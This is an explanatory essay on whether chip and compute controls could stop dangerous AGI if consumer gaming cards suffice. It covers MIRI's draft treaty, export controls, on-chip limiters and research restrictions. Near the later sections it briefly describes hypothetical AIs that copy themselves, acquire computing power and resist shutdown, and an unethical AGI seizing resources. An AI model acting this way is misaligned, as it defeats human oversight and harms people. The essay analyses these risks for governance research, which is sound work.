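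Defenders should have longer before such abilities reach a gaming card, since a large open model has to shrink first. By Byrnes's estimate, they would have three years after the method for AGI becomes widely known. Even one year is enough to find and repair many software flaws, but it is a short time to prepare for a new disease. The first authorised coronavirus vaccines came in 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. Nobody can make a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet, so preparation would have to rely on general measures such as stocks of protective masks, cleaner indoor air and systems that detect new infections early.

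## How hardware restrictions work and which computers they cover

Governments could give defenders more time by stopping anyone from training dangerous models. Most proposals for doing so restrict chips, because chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy almost for free.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern. Large-scale training uses thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to sell someone chips. Inspectors can count chips and measure how much they compute. Very few companies make these chips.

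*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI chip production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory used in AI chips. China is developing its own suppliers, but for now governments could cover most of the world's production by monitoring a handful of factories.

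Gaming cards pass through many of the same factories as data-centre chips. Nvidia also designs the RTX 4090, and TSMC makes its processor. A government could therefore control the supply of new gaming cards almost as easily. Controlling the cards after they are sold is much harder, because they go to millions of homes, where nobody can spot them from satellite images or electricity bills.

### Thresholds in law

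The simplest tool is a compute threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise. The Act doesn't forbid crossing the threshold, but the developer must then assess the model's risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report very large training runs. Owners also had to report clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

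Both systems depended on companies reporting their own figures. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no government has built an independent way to check these figures. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Software trained on such records has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

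No home user comes near these limits. At 8-bit precision, an RTX 4090 can do about 660 trillion operations a second, eight times its 32-bit speed. If it reached half that speed in practice, it would take about 960 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The agreement proposed at MIRI

Scher, Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI want much lower limits. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Either country could veto decisions by the technical body that sets the details. They describe their numbers as best guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

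The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model of December 2024. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to hand over the code, give inspectors access to the data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

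One RTX 4090 would take almost a year to reach 10²² FLOP and 96 years to reach 10²⁴, again assuming it runs at half its 8-bit speed. People could still fine-tune models at home as before, because the 30-billion-parameter example given earlier takes less than 1/5,000 of the computing that would need approval.

Limits on training can't be enforced if nobody can monitor the chips, so the draft also limits clusters. Any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB in total, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep and use their chips, but those with smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and connect remotely. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their connections exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same task. The last condition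 would cover home users who pooled their cards over the internet to train a model, but enforcing it would require detecting them.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s because of how long training would take. At half their 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do a medium-sized run in secret, but a banned one would take years. *Article V*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, says that very few individuals own that many chips, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be difficult to find, so a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

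Owners could keep smaller holdings where they are if they don't combine them, move them to avoid monitoring or use them for banned training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales for signs that someone was assembling a cluster. Registration would start with clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and reach those of just over 16 after two years. The timetable's entry for a single H100 is "Never". This timetable conflicts with the draft's Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. Two years seems more realistic, given what the authors say about finding small clusters.

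Inside the declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. They could also replace fast connections between chips with slow ones. This would hinder training more than running a finished model, because training by current methods needs far more communication between chips. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

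The agreement would mostly not restrict the running of existing models. The authors judged that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough to need such controls, but they warn that a model able to do catastrophic harm when run would require much more invasive ones. The draft is therefore meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing, and it would do little once people had one on their home computers.

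The coalition would also restrict research, because better methods would let a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce more capable models. The draft covers research that makes general-purpose AI better or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design of more efficient AI chips. An earlier version, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explicitly restricted "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". The later version drops that phrase from its list, but its commentary says the coalition might add research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, few enough for officials to interview them and keep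 track of their jobs.

### What 15,840 TFLOP/s and 28 nanometres refer to

Cogliati has described MIRI's proposal as restricting hardware that runs at 15,840 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) or more, or that is made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Both numbers appear in *Article II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they apply to different things, and neither sets a limit for a home computer.

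The first, the cluster limit, is 15,840 TFLOP/s, the combined speed of 16 H100s at 990 TFLOP/s each. The later version of the agreement gives 15,824 because it uses 989 TFLOP/s per chip. The same article also gives 15,840 as the rating of a single H100 in a different unit, total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes (990 × 16). Confusing the two units would make the limit 16 times too strict.

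The draft uses the 28-nanometre figure to define "advanced computer chips", and manufacturers have used processes that fine since about 2011. Nearly every recent laptop and phone contains such a chip. But for ordinary advanced chips, the draft restricts only sales of the chips, or of the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement. People in member countries could buy and use them freely.

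Graphics cards are a harder case, because the draft treats "AI chips" separately and its definition includes graphics processors. The definition also allows for hardware that people can adapt to AI. Officials would track each new AI chip until someone installed it in a declared facility. If gaming cards count as AI chips, people could keep the ones they have but might not be able to buy new ones for their homes. The draft leaves the exact definition to an annex. One suggested way to recognise an AI chip is by its large amount of high-bandwidth memory. Gaming cards use a cheaper kind of memory, so a narrow definition could leave them out.

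### How many gaming cards make a cluster

It takes 48 RTX 4090s to exceed the limit of 15,824 TFLOP/s. The limit assumes 16-bit numbers, and with those the card's matrix units reach 330 TFLOP/s, a third of an H100's speed. Dividing the limit by the card's usual speed of 83 TFLOP/s gives about 190 cards, which is far too many because that speed is for 32-bit numbers.

When a chip multiplies tables of numbers, it adds up many products, and it can keep the running totals at 16 or 32 bits. With 32-bit totals, the H100 reaches 989 TFLOP/s and the RTX 4090 only 165. If both chips were compared this way, an owner could have 95 RTX 4090s without crossing the limit on speed. But the agreement's formula uses the precision of the numbers being multiplied, not of the totals, and 54 cards would exceed the memory limit in any case.

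The table gives the number of cards needed to cross each limit, including a limit of 8 H100s that Scher and colleagues suggest the coalition might adopt later.

| Limit | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of 16 H100s | 48 | 38 |
| Memory of 16 H100s | 54 | 41 |
| Speed of 8 H100s | 24 | 19 |
| Memory of 8 H100s | 27 | 21 |

A gaming PC, or even a room with a dozen of them, is well below all of these limits. But price is less of a barrier with gaming cards than with H100s. At the RTX 4090's launch price of $1,599, 48 cards cost about $77,000, not counting the computers to hold them, which is less than a sixth of the price of 16 H100s. They would also draw about 22 kilowatts, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to exceed the limit by accident, though a small company could exceed it fairly easily.

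### Why the limits leave out small computers

Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end chips for data centres. They recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from controls. Badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and these dangers grow when an authority has to watch private homes instead of a few hundred industrial sites.

The exemption does little harm as long as only large systems are dangerous. But Sastry and colleagues concede that, as algorithms and hardware improve, "ungovernable" compute will become enough for risky abilities. Some specialised models, such as ones for military use, may already be dangerous without much computing power. The researchers conclude that governments need other methods for small-scale dangers. Their case for controlling chips therefore concerns the most advanced systems of a given time,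 and they do not claim that controls would contain an ability permanently.

How much computing the exemption leaves out depends on which chips one counts. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. These figures do not include gaming cards.

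The share in consumer devices is much less certain, but it can be estimated roughly. Manufacturers ship 30 to 40 million desktop graphics cards in a typical year. If 150 million are in use and the average one has a twentieth of an H100's speed at the same precision (about right for an inexpensive recent model), together they equal 7.5 million H100s, or a third of the combined total. Either assumption could be wrong by a factor of two, and the estimate leaves out phones, games consoles and laptops. The consumer share is shrinking, because companies have been adding AI chips much faster than people buy gaming cards.

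Most of the world's AI computing power is probably in data centres, but the amount in private hands is large in absolute terms. It is too dispersed for ordinary large training runs, but a single card can still run programs that fit on it.

### Export rules that reached gaming cards

Export controls are the only chip restrictions that governments have enforced on a large scale. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. The restrictions also cover chips made abroad. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the United States claims the right to block sales of these chips because nearly every advanced chip depends at some stage on American software or machinery.

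A stricter version of the rules in October 2023 covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. It exempted consumer chips only if their total processing performance was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 rates 5,285, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell it in China. Within about ten weeks, the company launched the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with 11% fewer processing cores and a rating of about 4,700.

Nvidia did the same with the RTX 5090, which rates about 6,700. The first version for China, in January 2025, did AI calculations about 29% more slowly, which put it just under the limit. After the US government began to restrict memory speed as well, Nvidia replaced that version in August 2025 with one that had 24 GB of memory, the same as an RTX 4090, instead of 32 GB.

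The controls made each card that Chinese customers could legally buy somewhat weaker, but they did not limit how many customers could buy or keep the original cards out of China. Workshops there took RTX 4090s apart and rebuilt them for use in servers, some with twice the original memory. The rules showed that a government can change what a consumer product does by pressuring one company, but they gave the government no control over cards after they were sold.

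The effect on Chinese AI as a whole is disputed. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the rules limit Chinese companies' computing but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a highly capable model at a far lower price than its American competitors. Chatham House credits better use of memory and artificially generated training data, not access to the most advanced chips. DeepSeek's chips are also part of the explanation. It trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to meet the 2022 rules and that lost little of its arithmetic speed. DeepSeek's success is therefore at least as much evidence of a gap in the first rules as it is evidence that chips matter less than people thought.

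The US government has since loosened its policy. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications for such chips case by case. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the reasoning: China may buy a chip once the United States is moving to the next generation, and the revenue helps pay for that generation. The H200 calculates three times as fast as the RTX 4090, which Nvidia had withdrawn from China two years earlier. Large sales did not follow at once, and in August 2026 Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter still assumed no data-centre revenue from China.

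### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling is the main weakness of export controls. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Location checks would make missing chips easier to notice.

In the usual design for checking a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it has, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not enough to find a particular building. The method works only if the owner cannot extract the key and keeps the chip connected.

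In May 2025 members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law. The categories of chips it covers are broad enough to include the fastest gaming cards. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who rent chips over the internet. Location checks alone would not prevent such rentals, because the chips don't move.

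Millions of cards already in use have no such feature. Their manufacturer could add a weaker version through a software update, but Scher and colleagues note that owners can decline to install it. The researchers expect updates to help mainly against individuals and small groups, not against governments.

### Limits built into the chip

A chip could also enforce a limit itself. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small circuits across the chip each hold an allowance of computation. The chip uses up the allowance as it works, then stops unless it receives a new licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an H100. In another design, a separate guard processor inside a sealed case monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip.

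Nobody has built a working prototype of either. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips would have the feature. A cheaper option is to use the counters already built into H100s to record how many operations the chip performs. But engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner can interfere with them through the chip's control software.

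Users have already defeated one limit built into consumer graphics cards. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could hardly find one. Nvidia responded by making its new RTX 3060 detect Ethereum mining and run it at half speed, and within months it extended the limiter to most of its other new cards. Miners recovered part of the lost speed during 2021 and all of it by May 2022, about 15 months after the first limited card went on sale.

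The limiter made new cards less attractive to miners for a while, but it did not end the shortage. Cards became plentiful in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices collapsed and Ethereum stopped using mining. Nvidia then removed the limiter. The company had full control of the design, and the limiter had to recognise only one well-known calculation. But the people trying to bypass it had a strong financial motive and could work on their own cards undisturbed.

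Limiting AI on gaming cards would be harder, because modern games use neural networks too. Nvidia's cards run them to sharpen images and generate extra frames, using the same matrix units that a language model uses. Slowing down all such calculations would make the games run worse, and allowing only approved networks would require a secure way to identify them. Leaving parts out is simpler. The RTX 4090 has no connector for the fast direct links that Nvidia uses to join its data-centre chips, and no software update can add one.

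## What remains of the restrictions if ordinary computers suffice

Nearly every restriction described so far leaves the owner of a single gaming PC alone. If such a PC could run a dangerous AGI, restricting hardware might be futile. The argument has five steps:

1. An AGI can run on machines that people already own by the million.
2. Someone will eventually produce the software.
3. The software will spread.
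4. Governments can't stop people from running it at home without extreme surveillance.
5. Limits on hardware therefore can't prevent dangerous AGI.

Byrnes accepts most of this, and in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he says such an AGI would be "abundant and ungovernable" without extreme surveillance. But he gives only a 75% probability that a PC with an RTX 4090 is enough. Even if every later step were certain, the argument would be at most 75% likely to hold for PCs of that class.

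He also cites sales of only 130,000 cards. Tens of millions of people own weaker cards, on which an AGI would have to be smaller or slower. The number of cards matters less if one copy of an AGI can do great harm, because a government that found 99.9% of the 130,000 would still miss 130.

Someone may well produce the software eventually, but whether restrictions are worthwhile depends on when. Governments might want only to delay AGI until researchers know how to build one that does what people intend. Limits on large clusters can slow the search for even a small program, because progress on neural networks depends heavily on how many experiments researchers can run. If the search would otherwise take centuries, as Yudkowsky guessed for the 1995 computer, even temporary restrictions can be worth having.

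Software tends to spread. In 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them publicly. OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters private, but about two years later an international group of researchers released BLOOM, a model of the same size. An AGI small enough for a gaming card would be easier to steal than today's best models because it would take less time to copy. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, copying 24 GB takes about half an hour and copying 1 TB takes about 22 hours.

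Whether policing home computers requires extreme surveillance depends on how complete the control has to be. Governments could stop sales of new cards and buy back old ones without watching anyone's home. In 1996 and 1997, Australia's government bought back about 650,000 guns, by common estimates between a fifth and a third of the guns in the country. A similar programme for graphics cards would reduce the number of AGIs people could run, but it wouldn't stop an owner determined to keep a card. Waiting for the cards to wear out would be slow. If a tenth of the remaining cards failed each year, about 45,000 of the 130,000 would still work after ten years.

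Graphics cards might not be the only hardware to worry about. *Compute Governance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses a method for training networks in which only a few units respond to any one input. The method looks up which units are likely to respond and skips the rest, which suits ordinary processors better than graphics chips. In one test, a machine with 44 processor cores trained a network 3.5 times faster than an Nvidia V100 graphics chip. If this worked generally, people could get around chip controls by buying used computers. The post argues that it probably won't, because few researchers have adopted the method, it doesn't suit every network, and it may not work at large scale. But Cannell's objection to Byrnes was that graphics chips waste most of their computation on sparse connections like the brain's, so ordinary processors might run a brain-like AGI comparatively well.

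All this makes a strong case that governments couldn't stop people from running a publicly available AGI on their own PCs. But hardware limits might still prevent anyone from creating the AGI.

### If running is cheap but training is not

How much the limits can still do depends on what it takes to train the AGI and to discover the method.

| Running takes | Training takes | What limits on large clusters can do |
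|---|---|---|
| A data centre | A data centre | Prevent training, and confine a trained AGI to known sites |
| A gaming PC | A data centre | Prevent training, but nothing once the parameters are public |
| A gaming PC | A gaming PC, with methods found on large clusters | Delay the discovery of those methods |
| A gaming PC | A gaming PC, with methods found on PCs | Almost nothing |

Byrnes doubts that the cost of training matters much in practice, because he expects the parameters of a trained AGI to leak. Barnett also worries about leaks. Since a model that runs on a few chips can't be recalled once it leaks, he wants governments to prevent everyone, even closely regulated organisations, from training one.

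The two are judging different policies. A leak can happen only if somebody has trained an AGI. Byrnes's objection is therefore strong against a system that licenses a few careful developers, and much weaker against a ban that binds everyone.

Barnett also argues that deleting a dangerous model would not undo its creation, because the developer could never prove to other countries that no copy remained. Training normally spreads many copies of the parameters over different chips, and engineers save more in case something goes wrong. Even tamper-proof records of the training might not be enough proof, because someone could reconstruct the parameters from signals that leak from the hardware, such as its power use. The developer's own staff would have the best opportunity to do this. Other countries would have to watch the developer indefinitely, and someone might already have taken a copy before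 they started.

In all, Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He calls five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- continued improvement in algorithms
- new methods that need much less training compute, or that make models dangerous by letting them run for longer
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of an AI that can copy itself, obtain computing power and adapt to attempts to shut it down

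For the last of these, he cites a RAND report that considered disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, or shutting down the global internet. He thinks even the pulses might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

All five involve knowledge or files that people can copy. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as merely difficult to reverse, but he also says very wide distribution of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. That second judgement fits gaming cards better, because they have many owners and most of those owners are not recorded anywhere.

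Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody can tell in advance when one of these points will come. He recommends locating existing AI chips, steering small customers towards renting chips instead of buying them, and perhaps stationing inspectors permanently at AI companies. These steps would cost little compared with halting AI, but they would do nothing about cards already in people's homes. He concedes that if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible, so his plan depends on training staying expensive for long enough.

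### A ceiling that falls

In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed that governments cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI and lower the cap as training became more efficient, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Barnett likewise says that governments must lower the threshold if it starts to allow dangerous models, and that they may also have to lower the size limit for clusters people can keep without monitoring.

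If methods kept improving at recent rates, the falling limits would soon cover computers in private homes. Under MIRI's draft agreement, 48 RTX 4090s are enough to exceed the limit for unmonitored clusters. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds every year and the cluster limit fell with it, the limit would be one card in three and a half years.

The table applies this to several rates of improvement. It also shows how long it would be before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest the draft allows, could match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that used 2025 methods.

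| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Delay from the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling | Time until the cluster limit falls to one card |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 14 years | 8.6 years |
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 11 months |

These figures are probably pessimistic for a world with such a ban. Many of the researchers would have stopped work, and some of the best-known improvements help mainly in large training runs. Governments could also leave the limits unchanged for some years if they first set them well below the danger level. But nobody knows where that level is, and the range in the table is too wide for anyone to say with much confidence how long a limit would last.

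Chips that measure their own use may come too late to help. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take five and a half to eight years to develop and distribute, and he warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few companies for much longer than that. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, it would have fallen by a factor of 420 to 6,600 by the time these chips were distributed.

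Ansari also argues that the chips need only reveal tampering, as the seals used by international nuclear inspectors do, rather than withstand every attack. This is a sensible standard for a data centre that inspectors visit regularly, but a broken seal on a gaming card at home is useful only if someone inspects the card.

### Limits on research

The ceiling could fall more slowly if fewer people were improving the methods. Barnett thinks governments could not restrain AI for more than a few months without some limits on research. He wants the limits to cover work that makes AI more capable in general and to leave as much other research alone as possible.

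That boundary is hard to draw. Quantisation and mixture-of-experts designs helped bring large models to gaming cards, but companies also use them to save electricity and to put AI into phones. A rule aimed only at training methods could miss these techniques, while a rule that included them would hurt many harmless products. Patel and Han's experiments suggest a further problem, because better data contributed more than better methods, and an inspector could not easily tell text collected for a stronger model from text collected for a search engine.

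Governments could restrict the publication of results or the research itself. Companies already withhold much of their research. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, secrets leak or someone else has the same idea.

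Secrecy delays a method's spread to home users, but the company that has the method can keep advancing. Even that company might advance more slowly if nobody published. *Background for “Understanding the diffusion of large language models”* points out that a leading developer is unlikely to discover every idea it needs, so it benefits from what others share. But secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice a dangerous method or check a company's claims about safety.

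American law has a precedent for restricting ideas. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Even if such secrets get out, a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get, whereas someone who learned how to build an AGI on a gaming PC might already own everything else they needed.

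Cogliati believes that preventing AGI would require limits on both computers and research, and he expects information to be harder to restrict than hardware. The MIRI draft proposes that officials keep track of AI researchers and interview them. Barnett thinks so few people have the necessary skills that a government would find it difficult to recruit many of them in secret. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, governments might not admit foreign inspectors to classified projects, and even a country with no secret project would struggle to prove that it had none.

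Interviews would be of little use if AI systems did the research themselves. Interviews would also miss a hobbyist who could find the method on a PC. If small machines are enough for both research and training, governments would have to depend on limits on research when those limits work worst.

### Going back to 1985

Cogliati (2025), in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, considers a limit on computing power low enough to be safe whatever program people run. He describes four possibilities: people could use only very weak computers, let AGI take control, ban powerful computers and hope that the remaining ones are too weak, or hope for rescue by aliens or a god. He compares present AI research to experimenting with 15,000 volts when people understand so little that they should be using five.

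He doesn't say which option humanity should choose, but he would gladly exchange a computer with 24 GB of memory for one with 512 KB if that got rid of dangers such as uncontrolled AGI and nuclear bombs. Commenting on LessWrong as jrincayc, he says he would accept limiting everyone's computers to about 512 KiB of memory and 2 MiB of disk space as part of a wider programme to protect humanity's survival.

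He is willing to go so far partly because he is fairly certain that people could have accidentally created an AGI by 2010, and he thinks it may have been possible by about 1985. To explain why nobody has seen one, he suggests that history splits into many quantum branches and that nobody survives for long in the branches where AGI appears. No record of safe computing could count against this idea, because survivors would see a safe past whether AGI was easy to build and deadly or just hard to build.

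His preferred replacement computer isn't clearly safe by his own standards either. It would have a CD writer and a slow network connection. One disc holds about 700 MB, over 300 times the 2 MiB of total storage he considers very likely to be safe. Owners of networked computers can also combine their memory.

A universal limit of 512 KiB of memory would also be much stricter than a return to the computers of 1985. Banks, airlines and weather services already used far larger machines, and the Cray-2, a supercomputer released that year, had up to 2 GB of memory. Modern hospitals, power grids and payment systems depend on computers even more. Governments would have to replace nearly every computer and phone in the world and search for the ones people had hidden.

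New computers would be easier to control than old ones. Cogliati suggests that only people who follow the limits should have access to the lithography machines that print circuits. Some older machines print such coarse circuits that even a whole wafer of memory might fall below the limit. The proposal doesn't require an estimate of how much hardware an AGI needs, but it makes enforcement about as hard as it could be.

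### A limit that permits only unethical AGI

A less extreme limit could have a different fault. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati (2026) argues that a limit set in the wrong place would allow AGI but rule out ethical AGI, meaning AGI that can correctly choose actions that do not harm others.

He imagines the smallest computer that can run an ethical AGI. Someone could delete the parts of the program that work out, for instance, which atoms other beings are using, and let it take whatever atoms it can reach. The result would still be an AGI but would fit on a smaller computer. The minimum hardware for any AGI is therefore probably lower than the minimum for an ethical one. If governments perfectly enforced a limit between the two, every AGI built would be unethical.

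Cogliati allows that there may be no gap. The smallest AGIs might work out ethics for themselves, or ethics might be easy to add.

One commenter thought the argument had little practical importance, because a hardware limit high enough to allow superintelligence would be fatal anyway. Cogliati replied that if a randomly created superintelligence had, say, a 10% chance of being safe, a limit that ruled out the safe ones would remove that chance. The commenter answered that the chance was infinitesimal.

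Another commenter objected that the gap can shrink as people learn more. An ethical AGI might need a thousand times the minimum hardware with current technology, but only twice the minimum once researchers understand what happens inside neural networks. A ban that gave them time to learn this would be useful. Cogliati replied that he had meant the lowest hardware requirements possible with any technology, which are physical constants. But people can build only what they know how to build, so the commenter's changing requirements are more relevant to a government choosing a limit this decade.

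Cogliati's 100% is also the probability that an AGI is unethical if someone builds one. He recognises that AGI itself is more likely when people have more computing power. The overall danger depends on both:

P(unethical AGI) = P(AGI) × P(unethical, given AGI)

If there is a 50% chance of an AGI under a loose limit, and a 10% chance that it would be ethical, the chance of an unethical AGI is 45%. Tightening the limit until it falls in the gap makes an unethical AGI more likely only if the chance of any AGI stays above 45%. This calculation leaves out the good that an ethical AGI might do, including protecting people from unethical ones, so the tighter limit would have to reduce the chance of AGI to somewhat below 45% to be worthwhile.

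A limit is more likely to fall in the gap if the gap is wide. Cogliati's range, from almost certainly safe computers to almost certainly dangerous ones, covers more than 12 powers of ten in speed. If a government picked a limit at random from that range, with every power of ten equally likely, the limit would fall in a thousandfold gap about 24% of the time and in a twofold gap about 2% of the time.

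The argument also assumes that the same limit would apply to every computer. Once somebody knew how to build an ethical AGI, a government that restricted private hardware could still let it run in a monitored data centre.

### The hardware overhang

Some people oppose delaying AGI because delay enlarges the hardware overhang. The later the software arrives, the more chips will be ready to run it, so AGI could change the world more suddenly and more people could control it. Altman wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination" and would probably lead to a slower takeoff because of the smaller overhang.

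If a gaming PC is enough, Byrnes is right that hurrying can't keep AGI from private individuals, because they already have suitable machines at home. But the total number of chips could still affect how quickly AGI changed the world. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips together had the 16-bit speed of about 45 million RTX 4090s. If each RTX 4090 could run one AGI, an AGI invented several years earlier would have had far fewer chips to run copies on. The overhang argument therefore still has some force, though hurrying also leaves less time to learn how to make AGI safe. OpenAI has also been buying enormous amounts of computing power, which adds to the overhang that Altman wanted to keep small.

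The argument is stronger for someone who believes AGI needs a large data centre, because developers might then have too little hardware now but enough after a delay. The argument is also right about a weakness in any training ban that leaves chip production unrestricted. If the ban ended suddenly, developers would have years of unused hardware available. Barnett's plan reduces this danger by sending new AI chips only to monitored data centres, where governments could switch them off.

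### Buying time for defence

Limits that eventually fail could still give people time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues explain why, using a simple model of how money becomes AI performance:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, fₕ converts the money into operations, and fₐ converts the operations into performance, *p*. Cheaper chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ. Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that a given amount of money buys, so the biggest spenders can reach abilities that nobody had before (the performance effect).

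The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But by then, developers with $1,000 or $1 million to spend could do much more with the money. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect developers with the largest clusters to reach most dangerous abilities first, followed by smaller companies and finally individuals. Governments that monitor the largest clusters can learn about a dangerous ability while few people have access to it.

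There are exceptions. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. An RTX 4090 could do that much in two weeks at full speed. Pilz and colleagues think similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon, and monitoring large clusters wouldn't reveal these tools. Small developers can also catch up when extra performance stops being useful, or when the leading companies slow down to work on safety. Byrnes thinks a small group could even discover a new method for AGI and use it before anyone with a large cluster does.

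The case for monitoring large clusters conflicts somewhat with a ban on large training runs. At half its 8-bit speed, an RTX 4090 would need about 48,000 years to match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 96 years to match the largest run allowed under the MIRI draft. If efficiency improved threefold each year, an ability that first appeared in the larger run would take about ten years to come within reach of one card running for a year, and an ability that first appeared at the draft's ceiling would take about four. The ban would delay a dangerous ability but leave less warning before it spread to ordinary computers. Barnett's answer would be to lower the ceiling before such an ability appeared, which requires knowing when it is close.

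Some critics would put most of the effort into defence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations are hard to enforce and make society more fragile, because so much then depends on those organisations. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the places where an attack would do damage.

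Pilz and colleagues partly agree. They suggest using the most advanced models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that a person with dangerous instructions can't easily get the materials. These measures help even if every limit on hardware has failed, and they also protect against people who don't use AI.

But Pilz and colleagues doubt that defence will always work. Even a very capable model may not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. If advanced AI systems are hard to control, using them for defence is dangerous. Defence can also threaten privacy, since protecting people from manipulation by AI might mean monitoring their private messages. For abilities that greatly favour attackers, the researchers think governments may have to restrict particular areas of research before the abilities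 spread.
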